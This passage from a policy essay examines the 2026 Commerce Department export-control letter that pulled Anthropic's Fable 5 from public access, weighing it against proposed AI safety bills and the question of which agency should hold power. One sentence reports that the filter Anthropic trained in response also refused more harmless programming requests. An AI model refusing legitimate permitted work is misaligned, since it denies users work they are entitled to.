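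The procedure was also unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that the department had regularly sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China. According to Kessler, these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, and this one went through no interagency review. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on June 16.

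Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the authority. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called it plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the doubts. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the model's parameters. The bureau had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The essay finds that argument weak because the bureau's rules do not treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

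A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. On June 26, before a court could rule, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

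Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a licensing term, but ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory license for AI models. The approval and the order are legally compatible because the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another section leaves every department's existing powers unchanged.

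### What the bill would have changed

The table compares what Commerce did with what the Under Secretary could have done if the bill had been law and Anthropic had sent its notice on June 9.

| | Export controls, June 2026 | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Everyone outside the company |
| Grounds | Military intelligence use abroad | Insufficiently mitigated risks of the five named kinds |
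| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | An explanation to the developer |
| Time limit | None | 90 days for the review, 5 more to report the result |
| Ways to object | Negotiation or a lawsuit | Re-review, appeal to the Secretary or a lawsuit |
| Partial permission | For listed organizations | None |

The duty to explain would have helped Anthropic most. The company spent the first days working out which weakness the government meant, and a written explanation would have let it start on the new filter at once. The bill would also have required a finding to concern the risk from the model, so distrust of the company's managers would not have been enough.

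The bill would also have made decisions easier to challenge in court, because it contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act. The export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from that act, so challengers must rely on narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

However, Anthropic's main defense, that rival models could find the same flaws, might have been weaker under the bill because its baseline excludes covered models. The defense would have worked only if one of the models that matched Fable 5 had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. Haiku 4.5 is a plausible candidate, though Anthropic has not published its training compute.

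The bill's process might not have been faster. Anthropic regained permission for Fable 5 in 18 days because it could bargain with officials and show them a fix, whereas a re-review under the bill could take 90 days. The bill also has no equivalent of the June 26 letter, which let selected organizations resume using Mythos 5 before the wider dispute was over.

Its internal appeal would have been almost useless here, because appeals go to the secretary of commerce and Lutnick had signed the letter himself. The appeal can protect a company from an overzealous Under Secretary, but it offers little protection when the secretary already wants the prohibition.

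The bill leaves export controls as they are, so Commerce could still have sent the letter. A secretary who wanted to act quickly could have bypassed the Office and used the older power, which requires no test, scoring guide or deadline. The public might not have learned much more under the bill's own procedure, since the Under Secretary would send Congress yearly statistics on the outcomes of reviews but would not have to publish decisions.

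That secrecy makes political motives hard to rule out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist when the letter arrived. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this but told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". No evidence shows that the controls were a punishment or a favor, but a company in Anthropic's position would have found it very hard to prove that they were. A published explanation would have protected the government's reputation as well.

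### Where later proposals put the power

Sponsors who want the most control over AI have tended to choose an agency other than the Commerce Department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would put the Energy Department in charge. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a new department to oversee advanced AI, alongside a ban on systems far more capable than people, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

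Senator Maria Cantwell's principles for an AI law emphasize government testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She prefers to have scientists at the national laboratories do the testing, which would use the Department of Energy's main strength without making it a regulator.

Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA the central technical decision, which models to cover. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the program together and need only consult Commerce, through NIST. The NSA has better access to secrets than any of the framework's candidates except perhaps Energy, and it understands hacking better than any of them. But it is also a spy agency that uses software flaws against foreign targets, so it has mixed motives when a model is good at finding them. The NSA suits an order concerned only with cyber abilities,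 but it has no special knowledge of pathogens and would have been a poor choice to administer the 2024 bill.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, which provides for 45 days of access before release, relies on the Commerce Department. Rep. Trahan's FRONTIER Act of July 2026 does too, and it has some striking similarities to the senators' bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a threshold of 10^26 operations and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules and license private organizations to check the largest developers' safety work.

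The secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A developer could demand a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

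These protections are much better than those in the 2024 bill, but the office behind them is weaker. The secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, with no mention of Senate confirmation. As *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, the act as introduced includes no funding, special hiring authority or even a section establishing the office. The senators provided all of these in 2024. A good law would combine their Office with Trahan's procedure.

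### Cruz's objection

In the dispute over Warner's bill, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected to concentrating so much power over AI in the Commerce Department. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Warner promised to keep trying after a Republican objection stopped his attempt (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

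Cruz has a point, because under the 2024 bill officials of one department would write the test, grade it, prohibit the release, set the fine and hear the appeal. The department's scientists could also come under pressure. Sen. Budd's office (2026) published a June 26 letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are right, a secretary who disliked a finding could keep it from the public and privately use or ignore it.

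Commerce already has much of this power. It removed Fable 5 from the market without a new law, and Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary program. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at the hearing, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that applied equally to everyone. Rejecting a statute leaves the secretary free to keep using this power without a deadline or a public reason.

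This answer works only if the statute replaces the informal power, which the 2024 bill would not have done. The FRONTIER Act tries to do so by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But a future secretary could still restrict a model by citing military intelligence instead, as Lutnick's letter did. To prevent that, Congress would have to bar the use of export controls to restrict public access to a hosted model, or at least attach the same hearing requirements and time limits to them.

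Dividing the work would address more of Cruz's concern. If the national laboratories ran the tests and reported to Congress as well as to Commerce, a secretary could not easily hide or invent a result. Commerce would still decide whether to stop a release, and a judge outside the department would hear the appeal.
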